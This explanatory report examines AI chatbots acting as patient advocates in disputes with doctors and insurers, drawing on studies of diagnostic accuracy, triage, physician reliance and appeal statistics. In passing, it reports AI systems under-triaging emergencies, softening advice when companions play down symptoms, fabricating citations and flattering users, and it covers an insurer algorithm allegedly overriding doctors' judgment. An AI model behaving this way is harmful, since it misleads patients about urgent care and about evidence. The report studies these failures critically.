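The Disability Rights Commission, which intervened in *Burke*, told the court about Jane Campbell, who was severely disabled by a muscle-wasting disease. When she had pneumonia in 2003, two senior doctors were inclined to think her life was so limited that she wouldn't want a ventilator. Her husband showed them a photograph of her receiving her degree, and they changed their minds. He had corrected their assumption about her life, which an advocate can do without medical training.

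The woman with cancer can ask her doctors which kind of futility they mean. Her advocate can then press for each step the AMA recommends: a discussion of her goals, a plan that both sides can accept, and a review by the hospital's ethics committee, with a right to appeal. If the two sides still disagree, the doctors should try to transfer her to a doctor or hospital willing to provide the treatment. An AI advocate could contact other hospitals if she permits it. If none will take her, the AMA doesn't consider her doctors ethically obliged to provide the treatment. The advocate can still insist that they relieve her symptoms.

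Appeals also become harder to manage as they become more common. The Intensive Care Society told the Court of Appeal that about 50,000 patients a year entered intensive care and 30 percent of them died, mostly after doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment. It estimated that the High Court's ruling, which required a judge's approval in many disputed cases, would lead to about 10 court applications a day. The Court of Appeal rejected that requirement. AI advocates could increase the number of disputes even if the law stays the same, because they make it easier for patients to object.

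### If doctors no longer know best

In all three disputes, the doctor decides which treatments to offer. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) argues that AI agents may change this norm and others. It draws on the idea of techno-moral change, which is that technology can alter people's moral standards as well as create new problems under the old ones. Mechanical ventilation, for example, changed how people thought about death and about doctors' responsibilities.

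Ranisch and Salloch suggest three ways AI agents could affect medical morality, which they present as plausible developments rather than predictions. The agents could change people's decisions, because a doctor who didn't use a superior diagnostic system might come to seem negligent. They could change relationships, because patients who are used to a confident chatbot may think less of a doctor who admits uncertainty. And they could change how people see the medical profession, which might become "one voice among others" in decisions about treatment.

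To test the argument, suppose an AI reliably knew more than any neurologist about which drug would help Dana. The norm most at risk would be the doctor's authority to decide which treatments are clinically indicated, because that authority rests largely on knowing more than the patient. But Dana wouldn't gain that authority. The AI might agree with her neurologist that she should wait, and her wanting the injections still wouldn't oblige anyone to provide them.

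Patients would keep the right to refuse treatment, because it never depended on who knew more. Ms B could refuse the ventilator even if her doctors were right about her best interests, and an AI being right about them would not have changed that. Treatment would still require informed consent, although an AI might do more of the explaining. Ranisch and Salloch also expect consent to remain central, but they worry that networks of AI agents could leave patients without a clear point at which to choose.

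Fairness and stewardship depend only partly on medical knowledge. An AI might predict exactly how much a scan would help each of 20 patients, but someone would still have to decide whether the sickest or those who would benefit most should go first. Ranisch and Salloch accept that no technology can remove such trade-offs. Doctors would also keep their freedom of conscience, though they would find it harder to present a moral objection as a clinical judgment.

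The AMA's ethics council bases the doctor's duty of loyalty on the patient's vulnerability and dependence as well as on the doctor's knowledge and resources. With a better-informed AI, Dana would be just as ill and would still need someone to prescribe her drugs. If she came to depend on the AI as she now depends on her neurologist, the council's reasoning would also support a duty of loyalty for the company that provides the AI.

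Ranisch and Salloch suggest judging changes in these norms by whether they serve the purpose of medicine, which on one prominent account is to promote and restore health. If patients, doctors and AI systems together got equally good or better results, it might be acceptable to give up some familiar features of the doctor-patient relationship. This test is reasonable for deciding whether doctors should keep their control over treatment options, but it works less well for refusals, since Ms B's refusal would almost certainly lead to her death. They also count well-being among medicine's goals, and a broad enough idea of well-being might cover her choice, but the right the High Court upheld doesn't depend on the patient choosing well.

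## When the AI and the clinician disagree about the medicine

Dana and her neurologist have so far disagreed about how long to wait. Suppose a question of fact now comes up as well. Taking painkillers too often can cause headaches. Her neurologist doesn't think this is happening to Dana, but her chatbot tells her it probably is. If the chatbot is right, cutting back on painkillers might help her more than the injections.

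Dana can infer that either the neurologist or the chatbot is wrong, but not which one. Each has information the other lacks.

### What each of them knows

The neurologist has examined Dana and seen how her headaches have changed over several visits. He remembers how similar patients did on the same drugs, and he knows local practice, such as which headache clinic has a short waiting list. The chatbot has only what Dana types or uploads, but it draws on far more research than any doctor could read, including work from outside neurology. It can also go through a year of her headache diary line by line, while he may have only a few minutes to look at it.

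A physical examination matters less for many diagnoses than patients might expect. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. A chatbot can take a history too, but the doctors in that study knew what to ask. If Dana types "my head hurts again" and the chatbot doesn't ask about painkillers, she may not think to mention them. The paper calls the difference between what patients say and what a diagnosis requires the "preformulation gap."

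Doctors can miss things in the same way. Dana might tell her chatbot about the over-the-counter pills she takes at school but not tell her neurologist, because he asked only about prescriptions.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 patients have the same question as Dana, and the neurologist and the chatbot both have all the facts. The neurologist answers correctly for 80 patients and the chatbot for 85. (These figures are made up.) The answer is yes or no, so whenever the two disagree, exactly one is right.

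If their errors are independent, the patients who fool the neurologist are no harder than the others for the chatbot. The chatbot is then right about 17 of the 20 patients he gets wrong, and he is right about 12 of the 15 it gets wrong. They disagree about 29 patients in all, and the chatbot is right about 17 of those, or 59 percent. In general, if *a* is the AI's accuracy and *d* is the doctor's, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is:

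a(1 − d) / [a(1 − d) + d(1 − a)]

If the two are equally accurate, the answer is 50 percent, whether both are mediocre or excellent. The table shows how other factors change the answer.

| Situation | Chatbot right | Neurologist right | They disagree | Chatbot right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts, independent errors | 85 | 80 | 29 | 59% |
| All the facts, but both are wrong about the same 10 patients | 85 | 80 | 15 | 67% |
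| Patients left something out with the chatbot | 60 | 80 | 44 | 27% |
| Patients left something out with the neurologist | 85 | 60 | 43 | 79% |

When the AI and the clinician tend to make the same errors, they disagree less often, and the more accurate one is right in a larger share of their disagreements. But they are less likely to be right when they agree. That likelihood is 96 percent if their errors are independent and 88 percent if they share ten errors.

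The AI and the neurologist are likely to make some of the same errors, because both rely on the same patient's story and much of the same research. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which trainee doctors did significantly worse on cases containing a detail that pointed strongly to the wrong disease. Such a detail could mislead a chatbot too. The two would share even more errors if the neurologist consulted the same AI model as Dana.

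Omissions make the biggest difference in this example. If half of all patients leave something out when they talk to the chatbot, it is right in only 40 percent of all disagreements, because incomplete accounts produce more disagreements than complete ones. Dana can count her painkillers for the past month, give the number to both the chatbot and the neurologist, and see whether they still disagree.

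The percentages also apply only when "yes" and "no" are about equally likely before anyone gives an opinion. If only 1 in 100 such patients had the condition, and the chatbot said "yes" while the neurologist said "no", the chatbot would be right about 1 time in 70, even with all the facts. This matters because chatbots can suggest rare diseases as easily as common ones. When there are more than two possible answers, the chatbot and the neurologist may both be wrong.

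What Dana should do also depends on how difficult or risky it is to check whether the chatbot is right. Even a 27 percent chance that it is would justify keeping a record of her painkillers, but not stopping a prescribed drug without telling her neurologist.

### How current models compare with doctors

Recent AI systems usually do better than doctors on written cases. One Microsoft system works through a case step by step while simulating a panel of experts. It diagnosed 83 percent of complex cases in a simulation, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), and Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. But complex cases favor a system with broad knowledge, and a generalist would normally refer many of these patients to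 a specialist.

Primary care is closer to what most patients ask about. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight physicians with a clinical AI called Doctorina and four leading general models on 150 synthetic consultations. Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis was correct more often than each physician's, by 7 to 47 percentage points. Doctorina also did better at choosing tests and treatments. Each physician handled only about 30 cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but no physician did better in any of the comparisons.

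Dana's original dispute was about treatment. In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), Andrew Parsons argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. Doctorina's treatment scores, which beat the physicians' by 15 to 38 points, are evidence against that claim. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial that is also evidence against it: doctors using GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it but didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. However, these tests compare each answer with the plan that experts consider right for the patient described in the case. The right plan for Dana depends partly on how she feels about injections and about several more weeks of migraines, and neither the chatbot nor the neurologist knows that until she tells them.

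AI systems do worse at triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, under 16 conditions. The tool recognized classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. For example, it told people with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within a day or two. When family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases often shifted, usually toward less urgent care.

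Some of the failures may be due to how researchers run these tests. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the models had to choose one of four letters and couldn't ask questions. It compared that format with ordinary patient messages and concluded that both format and ability affect the results, though it didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. The tool was also running on a small model, GPT-5 mini, according to the original study's log.

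Newer models still make dangerous mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. All three answered many questions well, and GPT-5.5 did best, but each made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases. Stronger models have since come out, but if a chatbot tells a patient to wait and her doctor tells her to go to the emergency room, she should still go.

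### When doctors hear from an AI

Doctors can also consult AI, so the disagreement may be between a patient's chatbot and a doctor who uses one. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomized trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. The doctors with AI didn't necessarily diagnose better than the AI alone, which suggests that they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

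*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 pairs of answers that physicians gave first unaided and then with a model's help. Physicians switched to the model's answer 64 percent of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their own answer 65 percent of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. In both situations, they made the wrong choice about a third of the time.

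Citations seemed to make doctors more willing to switch to the model's answer, whether or not it was right. When doctors thought a source supported the answer, they adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent otherwise, but they resisted incorrect advice only 35 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent otherwise. The doctors judged the sources themselves, so those who already found an answer plausible may have been more likely to see support for it. Even so, a patient's chatbot can add citations to every message, and a doctor who finds them persuasive may give up a correct opinion.

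Doctors don't seem to discount advice just because it comes from an AI. In a randomized study of internal medicine faculty, physicians followed advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed a human specialist or an AI had written it, according to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026). However, they received that advice as a professional consultation, and they might react differently if a patient showed them the same advice on a phone.

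### When patients use the models

An AI's accuracy in a test is of little use to a patient who can't get the same accuracy from it. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Some used a chatbot, and a control group used any source they liked. Given the full scenarios, the models alone identified relevant conditions 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, no better than the control group. Chatbot users often didn't give the chatbot enough information, and small changes in wording could lead to very different advice.

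That study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Its results are now dated, but they still explain why a model with a high test score may not help patients.

More recent studies with real patients are encouraging, but they measure other things. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults on Google's health app one of three chatbots. Two followed a structured process for preparing people for a doctor's appointment, and the third was an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to each patient, and about equally safe. People who used the structured chatbots also more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Because every group used an AI, the study can't show whether patients would have done just as well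 by writing their own notes.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients talked to Google's medical chatbot AMIE before urgent care appointments. In 57 percent of the 60 surveys doctors filled out about these visits, they said the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, doctors compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said patients arrived with their thoughts and questions organized. A feasibility study can't show whether the changes improved anyone's care.

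*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* may be the closest successor to Bean and colleagues' trial. It randomly assigned 6,360 people to diagnose common illnesses using either the Chinese AI model DeepSeek or a search engine. The trial ended in July 2025, but its results don't appear to have been published. The gap between models and their users has probably narrowed, since newer systems can ask for missing facts. However, no published trial seems to have tested this by giving current models to the public and scoring the diagnoses.

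Patients also can't rely on how convincing an answer feels. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants gave low-accuracy AI answers an average trust rating of 4.06, similar to the 3.85 they gave doctors' answers. They gave accurate AI answers 4.26. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, called sycophancy, could make this worse for a patient who has already made up her mind.

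### What a request does to a doctor's decision

Dana's request may change what her neurologist does, even if the chatbot that suggested it is wrong. The best experiment on this predates chatbots. In *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein, Feldman and colleagues sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care doctors. Some actors described the symptoms of major depression, and others described an adjustment disorder, which is distress after a stressful event and often doesn't call for medication. On each visit, the actor asked for a particular brand of antidepressant, asked about medication in general, or made no request.

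| Request | Prescription for major depression | Prescription for adjustment disorder | Minimally acceptable care for major depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 10% | 56% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% | 98% |
| Particular brand | 53% | 55% | 90% |

Asking helped the actors playing patients with major depression. Nearly half of those who didn't ask failed to get even minimally acceptable care, defined as an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health professional, or a follow-up visit within two weeks. But asking also led doctors to prescribe antidepressants to many actors whose symptoms probably didn't call for them. Among actors playing patients with adjustment disorder, naming a brand raised the prescribing rate from 10 to 55 percent.

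The requests also seem to have affected the doctors' diagnoses. NIMH, the US government's mental health research institute, reports that doctors recorded a depression diagnosis for 88 percent of the actors portraying major depression who asked for medication, compared with 65 percent of those who didn't. Among actors portraying adjustment disorder, the figures were 50 and 18 percent. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006) describes a later analysis, which found that general requests led to a more thorough evaluation than brand requests or no request, and made doctors more likely to ask about suicidal thoughts. An open question may work better than a demand because it gives the doctor a reason to investigate.

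The finding that doctors respond to patients' requests, in ways that can help or harm the patient, probably carries over to requests from an AI, but the percentages may not. The doctors in the experiment could prescribe a familiar drug on the spot, while Dana's neurologist has to justify an expensive injection to her insurer. On the other hand, the actors made brief requests, and a chatbot could send her neurologist three pages of studies. Kravitz and colleagues also measured only the doctors' initial decisions, not whether treatment helped, because the patients were actors who didn't have depression.

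### When the patient becomes difficult

A patient who keeps pressing may also make it harder for the doctor to think. In *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede and colleagues (2016) asked 74 internal medicine trainees to diagnose eight written cases. Each case had two versions with identical medical facts, one with a difficult patient and one with a neutral patient. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trainees' average accuracy was 0.41 for difficult patients and 0.51 for neutral ones. They spent about the same time on both.

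Mamede and colleagues think difficult behavior takes up attention that doctors need for the medical facts. The trainees remembered more of the difficult patients' behavior than of other patients' (26 percent compared with 18 percent), but fewer of their clinical findings (30 percent compared with 33 percent). The difference in recall of clinical findings is small, so it may not explain all of the loss in accuracy.

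Schmidt, Mamede and others found a similar effect in a companion experiment with 63 family medicine trainees, whose diagnostic accuracy was 0.54 for difficult patients and 0.64 for neutral ones. Reconsidering each case carefully improved their diagnoses, but most of the gap remained. In an editorial that Medical Xpress (2016) describes, Donald Redelmeier and Edward Etchells suggested that doctors use checklists or computer-assisted diagnosis to reduce such errors. If a patient's AI-written complaints contribute to a misdiagnosis, an AI might therefore also help correct it.

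The difficult patients in the companion experiment included one who made frequent demands, one who questioned the doctor's competence and one who ignored his advice. A patient who answers every recommendation with a chatbot's objections could come across as all three. The experiment also included aggressive and helpless patients, who have little in common with Dana. Both experiments used written cases and trainees, so they can't show how an experienced neurologist would react to a polite message, but they are a reason to keep the message polite.

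A patient's wrong suggestion can also distract the physician. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes a study in which 25 physicians watched videos of appointments and explained their thinking. In some videos, the patient suggested an incorrect diagnosis, was emotionally volatile, or spoke little English. Physicians often dismissed the suggestion, and they were more likely to miss important information when a video combined two of these complications. A frightened patient with a wrong diagnosis from her chatbot would bring two of these complications to the appointment.

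The timing of a suggestion may matter too. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, 297 British general practitioners diagnosed computer-simulated patients. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses early were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent of those who saw no list. Those who saw the list late were right 65 percent of the time, a difference from the no-list group that could be due to chance. Doctors may find it easier to consider an idea before they have settled on another. That would favor sending the chatbot's questions before an appointment, although second opinions from AI also helped in the 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* cites.

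### What disagreement does to trust

Disagreement can also change how a patient sees her doctor. Cheng Chen and colleagues tested this online with 135 American adults, as Tutella reports in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (2026). Participants had a short therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex," a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioral therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

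Participants had more confidence in the recommendation when CareBot agreed. When it disagreed, they saw the medical question as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier. Both effects occurred only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong among those who believed machines are more accurate and objective than people.

A patient should be less sure when two competent sources disagree, as the worked example shows, so seeing more uncertainty isn't necessarily a mistake. Thinking the doctor lazy is harder to justify, because the disagreement isn't evidence about his effort. The laziness result may not apply to Dana anyway. Dr. Alex offered the AI's opinion himself, which could look like outsourcing his job, whereas Dana consulted her chatbot on her own. She also already knows her neurologist, while the participants had just met Dr. Alex.

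A study of patients who had used AI and also seen doctors was more positive. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults and surveyed 546 others. People who thought more highly of the AI's explanations were more likely to say it had helped them check and understand a diagnosis, and people who said this tended to trust doctors more. But the survey can't show that AI caused the trust. People who trust experts in general may rate both AI and doctors highly, and patients whose AI regularly contradicted their doctors might have stopped seeing them and so been ineligible for the survey.

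Clinicians' reactions vary with what the patient brings from the chatbot. Jason Goldman was exasperated when patients cited chatbots against his advice to support a conclusion he considered dangerous. The doctors in the AMIE study received summaries with information they could use, and they said the chatbot helped their rapport with patients.

### Rescues and false alarms

Individual cases can support either the AI or the clinician. ChatGPT gave Patty Costello the diagnosis her doctors had missed, while AI pointed Ashwin Ramaswamy's patient toward an unsuitable procedure. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)* reports another AI failure.

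These cases show that AI can catch a missed diagnosis and that it can mislead, but not how often it does either. KFF's poll implies that roughly 85 million American adults use AI for health information in a year. If chatbots caught a missed diagnosis for 1 in 10,000 of them and seriously misled 1 in 1,000, there would be 8,500 cases like Costello's and 85,000 people seriously misled. Newspapers could then report a new case like Costello's every day, even though chatbots would be misleading ten people for every missed diagnosis they caught.

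The cases that become public are not a random sample either. A patient whose doctor confirms a chatbot's diagnosis knows the chatbot was right and has a good story to tell. One who was wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never learn what she had, and one who got a vague answer and recovered has nothing to report. To find out how often each side is right, researchers would have to record every disagreement between chatbot and clinician in a large group of patients, including those the patients never mentioned to their doctors, and check months later who had been right.

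## Contesting an insurer's denial

Dana's dispute with her insurer is narrower than the one with her neurologist. The insurer has written criteria for the injections, and her appeal has to show that she meets them. Much of that work is comparing documents, which an AI advocate can do well.

### From the denial letter to external review

An AI advocate should start with the insurer's stated reason, because an argument about medical evidence can't fix a clerical error. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). Administrative problems, such as missing information or a duplicate claim, made up 25 percent of the reasons insurers gave for refusing in-network claims. Excluded services made up 13 percent, and reasons reported only as "other" made up 36 percent.

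Stateline's *AI vs. AI* describes Mathew Evins, a 68-year-old Floridian who learned 48 hours before his back surgery that his insurer wouldn't cover it. He appealed with his doctor's help and then sent a chatbot-drafted letter, but neither worked. Sheer Health, a company that combines AI with human staff, found a coding error in his records that no argument about his back would have corrected. The insurer approved the surgery about three weeks later.

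The denial letter may not give the whole reason, but the insurer's claim file should, and most plans must let patients see it for free. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, advises patients to ask for case notes, medical assessments, phone logs and recordings of calls. The request should state that it isn't an appeal, because insurers have mistaken such requests for appeals, which could use up a patient's only appeal if the plan allows just one.

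An employer plan should respond within 30 days. A court can fine it up to $110 for each day it is late, but only if the patient sues. She can also ask the insurer to pause her appeal deadline until the file is complete. Her AI advocate should keep working to the original deadline unless the insurer agrees in writing.

Lee Mazurek, who has Crohn's disease, received a 55-page file from Cigna in which an employee had estimated that changing his treatment could save more than $98,000. Cigna told ProPublica that it suggests changes only when they are clinically appropriate and doesn't benefit directly from the savings. ProPublica also followed readers' requests to five insurers, and several sent the requested documents only after reporters contacted them.

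Suppose Dana's file arrives after two weeks, with the plan's criteria and the reviewer's notes. Her chatbot compares her records with each criterion. (These criteria are made up.)

| The plan requires | Dana's records show | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis of migraine | Her neurologist's diagnosis | Nothing |
| At least four migraine days a month | A headache diary with about twelve | Nothing |
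| Two preventive drugs that didn't work after two months or caused intolerable side effects | One that didn't work and one in its seventh week | A second failure |
| A specialist's request | Her neurologist's request, with his reservation | An answer to the reservation |

Dana's insurer hasn't disputed that the injections work, but she is one failed drug short of its requirement for covering them. The chatbot therefore asks whether any other doctor ever gave her something for her headaches, rather than gathering research on the injections. She remembers that six years ago a family doctor prescribed propranolol, a blood pressure drug that can also prevent migraines. She stopped after three weeks because it made her too dizzy to teach. Neither her neurologist nor her insurer knows this. With her permission, the chatbot requests the old clinic's record, since her memory alone would be weak evidence.

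That record could complete her case without counting her current drug as a failure. The chatbot sends it to her neurologist and asks for a short statement that propranolol is a recognized preventive and that she had good reason to stop taking it. He can sign this and still think she should finish her current trial, because his reservation is about the order in which to try treatments, and the plan's criterion is only how many have failed. Since the insurer already has his view, the appeal should mention it and explain why the criterion doesn't depend on it.

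Before filing, the chatbot should remind Dana that her current trial will end in a week or two and could settle the matter, while her appeal isn't due for months. If she has missed too much work and wants to file anyway, her letter can be short. It can have one paragraph per criterion, each pointing to an attached page, and cite a guideline that recommends propranolol for migraine. The chatbot sends the letter by the method given in the denial letter and keeps proof of delivery.

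The insurer might reply that three weeks of propranolol wasn't a fair trial. Dana would then have a better claim to external review, because she and the insurer would be disagreeing about medicine, not just the terms of her plan. Few patients request external review. KFF counted at least 5,881 external appeals from marketplace enrollees in 2024, about 4 percent of the internal appeals that insurers had rejected. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34 percent of marketplace enrollees knew they could have a right to an external appeal. An AI advocate should explain that right, and the deadline for using it, on the day an internal appeal fails.

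### False citations and exaggerated symptoms

Language models sometimes cite studies that don't exist, or real ones that don't support the point. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School told Stateline that a patient might be impressed by an AI's letter and not recognize a medical misstatement that causes her appeal to fail. An AI advocate should open every source it cites, find the passage that supports its claim, and drop the citation if it can't. Dana's letter needs only one guideline, and each additional citation would give the insurer another chance to find a mistake. A reviewer who found one might start to doubt her headache diary too.

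An AI advocate also can't exaggerate symptoms to meet an insurer's criteria, just as it couldn't exaggerate them to get the woman with back pain a scan. If the plan reserved the injections for people with 15 migraine days a month, Dana's chatbot could only argue that the threshold is wrong for her, perhaps because her attacks are unusually disabling, and warn her that this argument is less likely to succeed.

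### How often appeals succeed

The success rate of appeals depends heavily on the type of insurance and on what the insurer refused. Rates are highest in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of people on Medicare. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these plans fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of appealed denials in 2024. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the most recent figures, for 2025, but they aren't directly comparable with those for 2024 because they cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and leave out prescription drugs.

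| Insurance | Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Prior authorization | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | Prior authorization | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025 | Prior authorization | Not reported | 47% |
| ACA marketplace, 2025 | Prior authorization | Not reported | 43% |
| ACA marketplace, 2024 | Claim for care already given | Under 1% | 34% |
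| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | Prior authorization | 6.4% | 28.7% |

Medicare Advantage plans may overturn a higher share of appealed denials than ACA marketplace plans partly because failed appeals go automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to look carefully the first time. Marketplace patients have to request that review themselves.

The best recent figures for people with private insurance, including employer plans like Dana's, come from the Commonwealth Fund survey published in June 2026. Among people who challenged a prior authorization denial, 30 percent said the insurer approved the recommended care, a quarter said it approved a different kind of care, and a third said it still refused. Among those who challenged a claim denial, 33 percent said their bill was reduced or eliminated.

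About half the people in that survey who had a denial said they appealed it, while marketplace insurers reported appeals of fewer than 1 percent of denied claims. Both figures can be right, because the survey asked people about denials they remembered for care a doctor had recommended, whereas insurers count every rejected claim, including duplicates that a patient may never hear about. Some people may also call a phone complaint an appeal when their insurer doesn't.

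### What the 80.7 percent figure can't show

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 472,000 of these denials, and the insurers reversed about 381,000, which is about 80 percent of the appealed denials but 9.3 percent of all denials. Because nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, the 80 percent figure doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong.

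If *w* is the share of those unappealed denials that an appeal would have reversed, the share of all denials that appeals could have reversed is:

0.093 + 0.885*w*

| Share of unappealed denials that would have been reversed (*w*) | Share of all denials |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| 28.7%, as in traditional Medicare | 35% |
| 80.7%, as among those appealed | 81% |
| All | 98% |

The data alone can't narrow this range. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, or when a doctor's office knows it forgot to attach a test result, which would make *w* lower than 80.7 percent. But the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, and insurers still reversed more than 80 percent of the appealed denials. If the additional appeals had been much weaker, the success rate should have dropped noticeably, unless insurers' denials also got worse.

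Neither a successful appeal nor a failed one proves whether the insurer was right to deny the request. KFF notes that a successful appeal may have included documents that the original request lacked.

If AI advocates doubled the share of denials appealed, to 23 percent, insurers would receive about 472,000 more appeals. These would reverse about 381,000 denials if they succeeded as often as existing appeals, and about 135,000 if they succeeded only as often as appeals in traditional Medicare. Even if all of them succeeded, the reversals would amount to less than 1 percent of the 52.8 million requests that the insurers decided that year. An appeal could still matter a great deal to the patient. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 41 percent of people with a prior authorization denial said it delayed care, and 28 percent said it made a health problem worse.

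### Tools that write appeals

Claimable writes and sends appeals for patients, charging $50 for each. It sometimes sends copies to politicians and journalists. To prevent false citations, it restricts its software to a curated collection of medical studies, insurance law, clinical policies and earlier appeals. This also limits which patients it can help. According to PYMNTS, it could automate appeals for 28 conditions and 90 treatments in April 2026.

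Counterforce Health's free tool reads the patient's denial letter and policy, searches medical research, and drafts an appeal letter. It also sends copies to state insurance regulators to alert them to patterns of denials. Fight Health Insurance, an open-source project started by the software engineer Holden Karau, also drafts appeal letters from a patient's denial. A tool that takes a broader range of cases can help patients whom Claimable turns away, but they may have to check more of what it writes.

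Claimable says that about three in four of its users get their denials reversed. The figure means little unless we know how often the same people would have won without Claimable. It is much higher than the 43 percent reversal rate for prior authorization denials in the ACA marketplace, but slightly lower than the 2024 rate for Medicare Advantage. Claimable's users have chosen to pay for an appeal, and the company covers only treatments for which it has collected evidence, so their cases may be stronger than average. The figure could also depend on whether the company counts users who never reported a result.

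The evidence for Counterforce is an anecdote. A clinical coordinator at a North Carolina rheumatology practice told NBC News that she started getting same-day and next-day approvals after switching to it from manual appeals. Researchers could test these tools by randomly assigning patients with similar denials to use one or to write their own letters from a standard template, then comparing how many got the treatment and how long it took. If the template worked just as well, the benefit would come from appealing itself rather than from the AI.

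### How insurers use algorithms

Insurers have long used fixed rules to process claims, such as approving a scan automatically if the request includes a certain diagnosis. Newer systems learn from past claims and predict what the insurer should pay for. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the 93 insurance companies surveyed by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in 16 states used AI or machine learning for tasks that included prior authorization and disease management. The survey doesn't show how many denials an algorithm made or influenced.

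The best-known lawsuit over such a system concerns nH Predict. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used it to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving the hospital, by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff.

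The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the nH Predict algorithm replace doctors' judgment. Potter reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth's Optum division replies that the tool only helps staff plan care and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

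The 90 percent error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, according to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry. The complaint alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned but that only 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and about 1.8 reversals, and no one would know how many of the other 998 were wrong. A 2024 Senate investigation provides better evidence. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong, or whether the algorithm caused them.

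The court dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them but let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's analysis, describes a March 2026 order requiring the company to hand over internal documents about nH Predict, its expected savings and how it evaluated employees. The court refused to order the release of the algorithm's source code, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

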